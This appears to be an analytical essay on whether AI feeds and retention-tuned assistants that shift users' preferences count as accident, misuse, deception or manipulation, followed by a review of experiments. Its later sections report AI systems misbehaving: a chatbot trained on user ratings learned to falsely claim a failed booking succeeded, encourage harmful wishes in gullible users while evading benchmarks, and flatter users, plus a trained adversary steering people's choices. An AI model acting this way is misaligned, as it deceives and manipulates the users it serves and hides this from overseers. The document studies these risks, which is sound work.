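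A feed's effect on tastes might start as an accident but no longer be one once the company knows about it. That depends on what "intended" means, which people have argued about at length online. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" makes a risk sound unpredictable when developers failed to take an obvious danger seriously, and that "misuse" suggests they set out to do evil. The post is about existential risk ("x-risk"), such as human extinction, but a feed's effects may also fit neither word.

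In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents. A driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has still hit it by accident, and the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the useful distinction was whether the developers intended the bad result. Krueger asked him whether intending a result meant seeking it or merely being able to predict it.

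If intending a result means seeking it, the changes in users' tastes remain an accident however long the company has known about them. If predictable results also count as intended, the changes stop being accidental once an analyst shows managers the evidence. The second meaning suits a feed better because the company keeps choosing to run the feed after seeing that evidence, while a driver can't undo a crash.

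The openly tuned assistant is not an accident in either sense, because its operator wanted people to come back and they did. One could argue that the operator should have aimed at users' interests, and that retention was a poor stand-in for them. But this judges the result by what the company should have intended, which would make almost any wrongdoing an accident.

Even for the feed, calling the harm an "accident" may lead engineers to the wrong remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), groups AI risks by how developers could prevent them. One group is mistakes, where a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not predict. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The paper recommends ordinary safety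 engineering, such as testing, as likely to work well against mistakes. But someone who tested a feed one recommendation at a time could approve every clip and miss a change in the user's taste that took two months.

### Profit as misuse

When the operator of a feed or an assistant earns money while its users lose sleep or drop old interests, this may be misuse in the wide sense, meaning any unethical use of AI. For example, if a manager reads that the company's app has given teenagers a habit they are trying to break, and orders more of the same, most people would call that unethical. But the wide sense can't help anyone decide which cases are bad, because one has to judge that the operator is acting unethically before calling it misuse.

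Misuse in the narrow sense requires someone who means harm, and people can profit from a changed preference without meaning harm. For example, a piano teacher earns more if her pupils come to love music.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) better describes what is wrong with some of these profits. It argues that developers owe users the loyalty of a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, as a trustee must. A developer who gains from engagement and also controls the features that affect users then has a conflict of interest. Letting that gain govern those features breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody comes to harm. Feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no such conflict, so the piano teacher mostly avoids it if she earns more by teaching better.

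On this view, a company must do more than correct one bad behaviour. Suppose an assistant learns to sulk when users say goodbye, and engineers train it to stop. The company still earns more when people stay, so it will face the same temptation with the next feature. This argument is weak where it assumes that a software company owes its users loyalty. A shop doesn't owe its customers loyalty, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duties don't currently extend to chatbots. The case for such a duty is stronger for an assistant that people ask for advice than for a feed they open to pass the time.

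The term "misuse" also focuses on the user, when the concern here is the operator. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, so their remedies are to train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious requests, and restrict access. None of these stops an operator who chose the objective and already has full access.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) looks at this situation in customer-service chatbots. It describes the operator as the system's owner, not its attacker, and says that harm reaches customers through fluent advice. It also notes that developers train language models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. If a furniture shop tells its chatbot to push expensive mattresses on customers who mention sleeping badly, and the chatbot does so, the ranking has worked as designed and a security team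 would find no break-in.

### Hidden influence as deception

The case for calling this deception is that users don't know what is happening to them. A woman who thinks she is just relaxing with music videos may be acquiring a taste that suits the site.

However, not knowing something is different from believing something false. Most people have no view about what a feed does to their tastes, and in the case of the drifting feed nobody tried to give them one. It would be deception if the company advertised that its feed only reflected what people already loved while its own analysts reported otherwise. But even if the company withdrew the advertisement and was honest from then on, the feed would go on changing people's tastes as before.

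Manipulation is a more natural word for secret influence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, including their desires, emotions and habits. They contrast it with persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgment, and with coercion, which leaves the person only one acceptable option. They regard deception as one of several ways to manipulate people.

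Two of their examples show that whether influence counts as manipulation depends largely on whether it is hidden. In one, a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and her friends parade martinis in front of her. This is unkind, but she can see what they are doing and treat it like any other temptation, so they have not manipulated her. In the other, different friends know that she worries about her weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though the articles are true and she would agree that her decision is good.

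Few people understand the psychology behind an advertisement or a warning label, but Susser and colleagues don't count an influence as hidden if people are roughly right about what it is for. Smokers, for example, can guess why there are gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put them there so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would be hidden. By this standard, an assistant tuned to retain users would be manipulative if its operator let them assume that its warmth was only there to help them.

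They count one reported practice at Facebook as clearly manipulative, if it happened. In 2017 an Australian newspaper described a leaked document about how the company could identify when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless" and let advertisers target them then. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools for that purpose.

But Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend to hide the influence. A feed trained on clicks might learn to show certain videos to unhappy teenagers without anyone at the company choosing this or knowing about it. This would not be manipulation under their definition, even though the teenagers would be in much the same position as in the Facebook case.

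The openly tuned assistant falls outside the definition for a different reason. Its operator has announced the objective, which also puts the assistant outside the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where AI manipulation means covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. Susser and colleagues would have to say that the assistant's users were either coerced by an influence they couldn't resist or persuaded by bad reasons to give in to one they could. That account fits someone offered a tray of martinis, but it poorly describes a year of pleasant conversations in which the user could have stopped on any day and never faced a decision about whether to prefer the assistant to her friends.

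### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues wanted an account of manipulation by AI systems that also covers cases the designers didn't intend. They found four ideas in earlier definitions.

- **Incentive.** The system would earn more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Intent.** The system acts on that incentive reliably, and it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness, and it doesn't excuse the designers.
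- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The person would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did.

The drifting feed can have all four, so it can count as manipulation even if everyone at the company is innocent. For this case, that makes the definition clearly better than one that depends on a human manipulator's intent.

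None of these marks is easy to establish. A system may never discover an incentive to manipulate, so the incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, because a system acting at random could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent is meant to exclude such cases, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. One approach is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts. In a simulated feed, for example, researchers could stop interviews from turning viewers into fans of a band. If the feed then found another way to make fans, that would suggest the first result was more than luck.

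To measure covertness, researchers could ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear which facts people must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. They might not know that a system is choosing for them, or they might know that but not know how engineers trained it. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a do-nothing policy in the formal model of Bob and his conspiracy videos.

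Carroll and colleagues think it goes too far to call all intentional influence manipulation, even though doing so would avoid arguments about harm. Software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without that incentive. Users can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender to get her more interested in mathematics.

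The four marks don't settle the case of the openly tuned assistant. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. On their view, if a person knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it, the system is persuading her, and if she knows but doesn't agree, it is coercing her. But it is unclear what counts as meaningful agreement. A user who has read that the company trains for retention knows the objective, but may have no idea that in a year she will have stopped phoning her sister. Some people also know exactly what an app does to them, dislike it and keep using it, and "coercion" seems the wrong word when they could delete the app at any time.

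For such people, it is more useful to ask whether they could direct, question and stop the change. Secrecy is one of several things that can prevent this, because people can't question a change they don't notice. But an operator can also be fully open and still make its product very hard to give up.

### Whose intention sets the standard

Most of these disagreements are about whose intention counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four places to look for the intention behind an AI system's behaviour: its designers, the product or service, the user, and the behaviour's foreseeable effects. These give different answers in the case of the woman who became a fan over one weekend.

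| Source of the intention | What it was | How her new taste looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The designers | To get more viewing, with no thought of anyone's taste in music | An accident |
| The service | To keep people watching, since viewing pays for it | The service working well |
| The user | To hear one song on a Friday evening | A failure, unless she is glad of it |
| Foreseeable effects | Whatever a careful company would have expected the feed to do | Intended, if the company had good evidence that this happens |

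Shah and colleagues rely on the developer's intention throughout. They say misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. This suits their purpose, which is to help developers prevent disasters that no developer wants. But it means that an assistant tuned to retain users can't be called misaligned for doing so as long as the developer wants retention.

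Under this standard, whether an assistant counts as misaligned also depends on what its developer has written down. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two such documents. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids an assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says the company does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. If Claude knowingly made users dependent on it to raise Anthropic's revenue, it would count as misaligned because it would be going against its developer's stated intent. An assistant that had the same conversations but came from a company with no such rule would count as a success, even though its users would be no better off.

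*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) avoids this result by treating alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. It can therefore be misaligned even when it does exactly what its developer wants. This seems better than a standard that leaves the user out, but it requires someone to judge how much favour is too much, and the work often relies on an intuitive sense of proportion. That judgement is especially hard for preference shaping, because the user's interests may look different to her before and after the change.

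### Competition between operators

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a further category, structural risk, for harms that come from how technology changes the situation in which people act. Their main example is the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one reading of history, tightly linked timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the First World War.

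As a rough test, a risk is structural if it would remain much the same had one person or company behaved differently. Suppose three video apps compete, and one stops optimising for viewing time. If its users move to the other two, people's tastes change about as much as before, and the problem is structural. But if the users stay and watch less, that company could have solved its share of the problem alone.

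Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars.

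Structural risk therefore helps explain why operators choose objectives such as retention. It is less useful for describing what a system trained on that objective does to a person, which would be the same if the operator had no competitors. Rohin Shah commented on Krueger's post that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The term can therefore understate the responsibility of a company that could afford to stop using such an objective but didn't.

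### Aligned with the operator, at odds with the user

*The Frictionless Double*, an essay from May 2026, focuses on the conflict between operator and user. In one example, people train a language model on their own messages and keep the replies that sound like them, so the user decides what counts as a good result. The essay then describes a hypothetical company that builds similar models of millions of people from data it already holds, such as payments, locations and app use. The company would choose the goal for these models, which may be sales, votes or return visits. People's hesitation gets in the way of these goals, so the system learns to remove it.

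According to the essay, this risk does not fit the usual categories of accident, misuse and deception. The AI does what its principal (the party it works for) asks, and the principal is a company rather than the user. There may be no deception, since the company can be open about its aims and still succeed. There may be no obvious misuse, since no single output is harmful and the damage builds up over months or years. Tests that examine one prompt and one reply at a time would not find that damage.

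The essay overstates some of this. Misuse can be ongoing rather than a single event, as when a government misuses face recognition for decades. The essay also predicts that stronger models will soon need very little data to imitate anyone, but tests of digital twins have so far found that language models miss most of what is specific to one person. The point about operators and users doesn't depend on that forecast, because an operator with only a crude model of its users can still profit at their expense.

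A commenter objected that the real goal of alignment is to be able to point an AI at any target and verify that it isn't pursuing a different one, and that if a company can't do this, its AI could cause a disaster no matter what the company knows about human needs. The essayist conceded that the essay's argument doesn't challenge alignment in this sense, but replied that a system can be aligned with its operator and misaligned with its user. If the operator wants retention and the system provides it by wearing down people's resistance, the system has hit its target while leaving its users worse off.

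Both are right, because they use the word differently. In the commenter's narrow sense, a system is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants, so the retention-tuned assistant is aligned with its operator. Achieving this kind of alignment is a real and difficult engineering problem. Even an operator who sincerely wanted to protect its users' independence would have to solve it, or its system might pursue something else. But solving it only ensures that the operator gets what it wants, so whether users keep control of their own preferences then depends on the operator.

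The essayist also made a stronger claim, that a system can satisfy a user's expressed preferences and still work against her future agency, meaning her ability to make and carry out her own decisions later. This can happen without any conflict between user and operator. The perfect butler worked only for the man he served. A woman who runs a model on her own laptop, and retrains it each week on the replies she liked best, is both operator and user. Nobody profits at her expense, but after a few years she may find it hard to put up with anyone who disagrees with her.

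## What experiments show about feeds and steered choices

Simulated users can't show how much feeds change real people, but researchers have run several large experiments, mostly about politics, with people using real feeds or close copies of them. They measured what people did, such as watching and following, and what they thought about policies, events and other people, but seldom what they wanted.

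### What people watch and follow

The clearest effects are on behaviour. In 2023 the social network X let its users choose between a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic one, which reorders those posts and adds others. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

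News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in the algorithmic feed, which had more posts from entertainers and political activists. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were about five percentage points more likely than those who stayed to say they used X at least as much as before, and about four points more likely to follow a conservative account.

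Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly picked the next from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for half the participants, and three did for the rest. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

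Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. In one study, it also led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, it led moderates who started with a conservative video to watch for 4.9 minutes less.

However, people picking at random from the slanted menu would also have watched about 12 points more of the side they started on. Much of the effect therefore came from the change in people's options and is not evidence about their tastes. Participants did have tastes of their own, since with either menu, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side four to five points more often than they would have by chance.

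There is therefore good evidence that feeds change what people do, though part of this claim is almost true by definition, since nobody can click on a video that the site doesn't show.

### Smaller and less consistent effects on opinions

The same experiments found much less change in what people thought. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone in the middle to about the 55th percentile. They didn't become more likely to identify with a party or more hostile to the opposing party. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test this reliably.

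Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their first three studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted menu made no clear difference except in two groups in the third study. It moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth study, people could not choose their videos. Those who watched a sequence that grew steadily more extreme ended up with opinions no different from those of people whose videos stayed equally extreme. This is evidence against the popular "rabbit hole" story, at least for one session about the minimum wage. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate than the video itself.

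Researchers have had more success by targeting particular kinds of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which the journal Science published in 2025 under another title, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, a language model identified posts that combined several kinds of political hostility, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working together. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, and each group had its own control group.

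People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is equivalent to three or more years of the trend in American party hostility. This comparison makes the effects sound large mostly because the national average moves slowly. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as big as reported.

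The hostile posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer of them reported about five points out of 100 less anger and four points less sadness. People who saw more reported similar increases. These differences were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

The intervention did not significantly change how much time people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked things. A company might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, although a larger study could still find a small loss. About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

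An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising too far from the size of these effects, because the experiment ran at the height of an election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The experiment on X's own algorithm ran in a calmer year and found no change in hostility between parties. Feeds can change what people think, but the average changes so far have been small and depend on the platform, the posts and the question.

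### Did the effects on X last?

In the seven-week experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed users' opinions, but surprisingly, switching it off did not change them back. The table shows the share of each group that fit each description at the end of the experiment.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
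| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of the differences between the last two are. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has lasting effects. They suggest that it leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they keep seeing after they switch back. To check this, they worked out what participants would see on the chronological feed at the end of the study. People who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would see about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who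 had never switched.

This is good evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on what someone sees. The evidence that changes in opinion last is weaker, because the team never turned the algorithm on for anyone, then turned it off and surveyed them again. It inferred that the changes last from different people, who had used the algorithm before the study and kept their views when they stopped using it.

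People on the chronological feed may also have differed in other ways, since the algorithmic feed was the default and they had deliberately chosen the alternative. They were slightly older than the others and more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%). The results held when the team reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But the researchers acknowledge that people who like to control what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it.

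Persistence could also explain why earlier experiments at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found so little. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of these users. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

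Both experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. If the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it might not undo that. Some studies in which people left Facebook completely did find political effects. In one from 2018, people who deactivated their accounts became less polarised. This fits the explanation, because they lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, but they also lost everything else on Facebook, which could have caused the change instead.

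### Influence or selection

Outside experiments, people who watch extreme videos often have much more extreme views than people who don't. This gap can appear even if the videos never change anyone's mind, so it doesn't prove that the videos made people's views more extreme.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 believe a conspiracy theory. A channel about the theory attracts 80 of them, along with 20 curious people who don't believe it. Then 80% of the channel's viewers believe the theory, compared with about 2% of everyone else, even though all 80 believed it before they started watching.

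This kind of selection seems to be common on YouTube. Liu and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues, who found that people who watched extreme channels tended to be subscribers already, and that watching was correlated with hostile attitudes to women. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked people's browsing and found that they often reached radical videos through links on other websites. In a later study, the same researchers compared real users with bots that started from the users' histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes one of them, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. The bots have no opinions to change, so this is evidence about what YouTube recommends but not about how the recommendations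 affect viewers.

Selection and influence can also reinforce each other. Someone with a mild interest in a subject clicks on a video about it, the software recommends more, and the interest grows. A subscription may then reflect earlier recommendations as well as earlier tastes, as it did for some people on X. Chen and colleagues' results don't rule out that the algorithm first introduced viewers to the channels they later subscribed to.

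Random assignment deals with this problem because it doesn't depend on what people already believe. But if researchers choose every video, they measure what happens when people have to watch things they would normally skip. Most people who dislike a video on a real site leave it, so the effect on people who can't leave may be a poor guide to the effect on the site. Liu and colleagues therefore randomised the menu of videos and let people choose from it. This measures a recommender's effect on people who can refuse its suggestions, which is closer to what an operator controls. The researchers think letting people choose may also be one reason the effects were small, because people then see fewer of the opposing arguments that could persuade them.

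The same difficulty affects studies of taste. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which a film site's recommendations became narrower over time, and people who followed them had a good experience. The recommendations may have narrowed those people's tastes, or the people may have been satisfied because the software had correctly identified their tastes as narrow.

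### Why weeks can't settle years

A null result after a few weeks, or 23 minutes, is compatible with a large effect after several years. It depends on how much of each small change survives. Suppose that one evening on a feed moves someone's opinion by an amount *d*, and that a share *k* of any shift remains by the next evening. After many evenings, the total approaches

total shift = *d* / (1 − *k*)

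Suppose each evening's shift, *d*, is 0.002 on Liu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, far too small for them to detect. If half of each shift remains the next evening, the total never exceeds 0.004, which is too small to matter. But if 99% remains, the total approaches 0.2, enough to turn a moderate into a committed partisan. An experiment that lasts one evening would give the same null result in both cases. Researchers would have to measure people again after a delay, or expose them many times, to tell the two cases apart.

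An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one viewer in a hundred moved by half the length of the scale and the others didn't move, the average would shift by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a small, very susceptible group. They also had trouble recruiting enough people for such a long task and doubt that anyone could find much smaller effects under controlled conditions.

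Experiments on individual users also miss the effects an algorithm has on a whole platform. When a Facebook user in the Meta experiments moved to a chronological feed, her friends stayed on the algorithmic one, and politicians and journalists kept writing posts to suit it. If the algorithm has changed what people post, she would still have seen those changes in her feed. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers.

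These are reasons to keep an open mind about long-term effects, but they are not evidence that such effects exist. The table from X hints that the effects may level off. After seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithmic feed held much the same views on Trump and Zelensky as people who had been using it all along. If the effect built up steadily for years, the long-standing users' views should have shifted much further. This is only a hint, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect over a decade can be estimated by scaling up a seven-week effect in proportion to time.

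### A machine trained to steer choices

Nobody designed the feeds in these experiments to push people towards a particular opinion. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a simple game to see what software could do when trained to steer people. A player repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square, and sees a smiling or sad face after each choice. Each smile is worth one cent.

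Before each turn, the software set whether each square would win if the player chose it. It was meant to get the player to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns over the game, so it could not favor the target by giving it more.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary in many games against this model, because practising on real people would have taken too long. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target on 70% of turns, although equal rewards might suggest 50%.

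In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target square early, until the player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. Some simulated players tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary learned to place a reward on the other square on the next turn.

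Accurate prediction was important to this. An adversary that had trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58% when the researchers tested it against the model of people.

The method worked in two other tasks. In one, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made 11.7 mistakes on average when the adversary arranged the order of the shapes and 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary received no information about the individual player, so it relied only on how people in general behave. In the other task, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner over ten rounds. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid them generously at first, then kept more and more. Another, trained with the same method to make the two players' earnings equal, steered people towards a fairer result.

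The players wanted smiling faces throughout, so the experiment didn't change their preferences. The adversary controlled their evidence and gave them a false impression of which square was better, so choosing the target was reasonable given what they had seen. The stakes were also tiny, and a two-square game lacks most of the things that help people resist influence, such as friends, other sources of information and the option to leave.

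Dan and Loewenstein introduced the game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models can steer choices better than general psychological principles. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper, proposes an auditing method to catch such steering. The method is based on its finding that these adversaries change the whole pattern of how people respond to rewards, rather than manipulating them turn by turn. Auditing a real feed would be harder, since its rewards include jokes, news and messages from friends.

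### Whether feeds change what people want

By the test set out at the beginning, a feed has changed someone's preference only if she would now rank the same options differently with the same information. None of the political experiments tested this directly. The closest result is from an experiment on X in which participants ranked policy areas by importance. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime. This ranking is a stated preference, but someone who has read many posts about crime may rank it higher because she now thinks there is more of it, while caring about safety as much as before.

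The accounts people follow are slightly better evidence, because people chose and kept them. But following takes one click and continues by default, so some users may have lost interest long ago and never bothered to unfollow.

The best-known experiments on taste are three laboratory studies by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*. In two of them, people saw a recommender system's rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and then immediately rated it. The researchers had altered some of the system's ratings. People who saw higher ratings gave higher ratings, and the effect grew in proportion to the alteration. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just copying the last number they had seen. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt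 and colleagues (2019) note that recommendations also affect people's economic behaviour, and look for ways of displaying ratings that reduce the bias.

This fits the evidence that people often make up a preference when asked for one. It is also another way a system's influence can inflate its measured accuracy. But the experiments don't show whether people enjoyed the programme more or only rated it higher. They also measured ratings straight after viewing, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

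A study of music comes closer to showing a lasting change in taste. For 12 weeks, Porcaro and colleagues (2024) gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music, which few of them knew or liked. The listeners became more open to the genre, which is good evidence that repeated recommendations can widen someone's tastes. The participants knew what they had signed up for, so the study looks more like Daniel's case than Elsa's. It doesn't show whether a feed trained on clicks would widen or narrow people's tastes.

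The claim that feeds change what people want is plausible but has little direct support. Recommendations can shift how people rate things, and probably what they are willing to listen to, but nobody has shown that an ordinary commercial feed gives large numbers of people lasting new preferences.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to different feeds for several months and then take the feeds away. Researchers would then offer everyone the same choice of music or films, with the same information about each, and repeat the offer a year later. They would also ask participants whether they had noticed their tastes changing and whether they were glad of the change. The operators of large feeds are in the best position to run this study, since they already test different versions of their products on randomly chosen users. They would mainly have to keep measuring after people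 stopped using the feed.

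## What experiments show about chatbots and assistants

A feed selects from content that other people have made, while a chatbot writes a new reply for each person and can adapt it to what they just said. Companies can also ask users directly whether they liked a reply, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Researchers have studied how training on this feedback changes the models and how the resulting replies affect people.

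### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on ratings from its users as well as from paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones.

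Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal and gave good ratings to replies that supported this, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. The chatbot also learned to tell users that their flight was booked when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. In another setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This resembles Bob's case under the final-reward objective, because the approval that counts comes from someone the chatbot has already influenced.

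Researchers also tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. In one version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations did so, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. An operator who read a hundred random conversations would find about two bad ones at most.

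After this training, the model scored the same as before on standard public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too much, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

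These simulations show what training does when some users reward bad advice, but they don't measure how many real users do this. They also covered only conversations of one or two exchanges. The team tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable, so the experiments don't test whether a chatbot would learn to change someone's tastes slowly for a later reward.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

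A milder version of this problem occurred in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people noticeably more and was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to train the model to avoid sycophancy and acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

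Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its ChatGPT update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its usual evaluations and small user trials found nothing wrong. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

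This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the update changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be. But it fits the simulations, in which rewarding users' approval also made a model worse in ways that ordinary tests missed. The problem with the GPT-4o update was easier to notice because it affected users in general, and a model that flattered only two users in a hundred might have stayed in service much longer.

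### How much models flatter

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers with human advisers. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They selected only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The forum can be wrong, but it's hard to believe that it was wrong about half of these quarrels.

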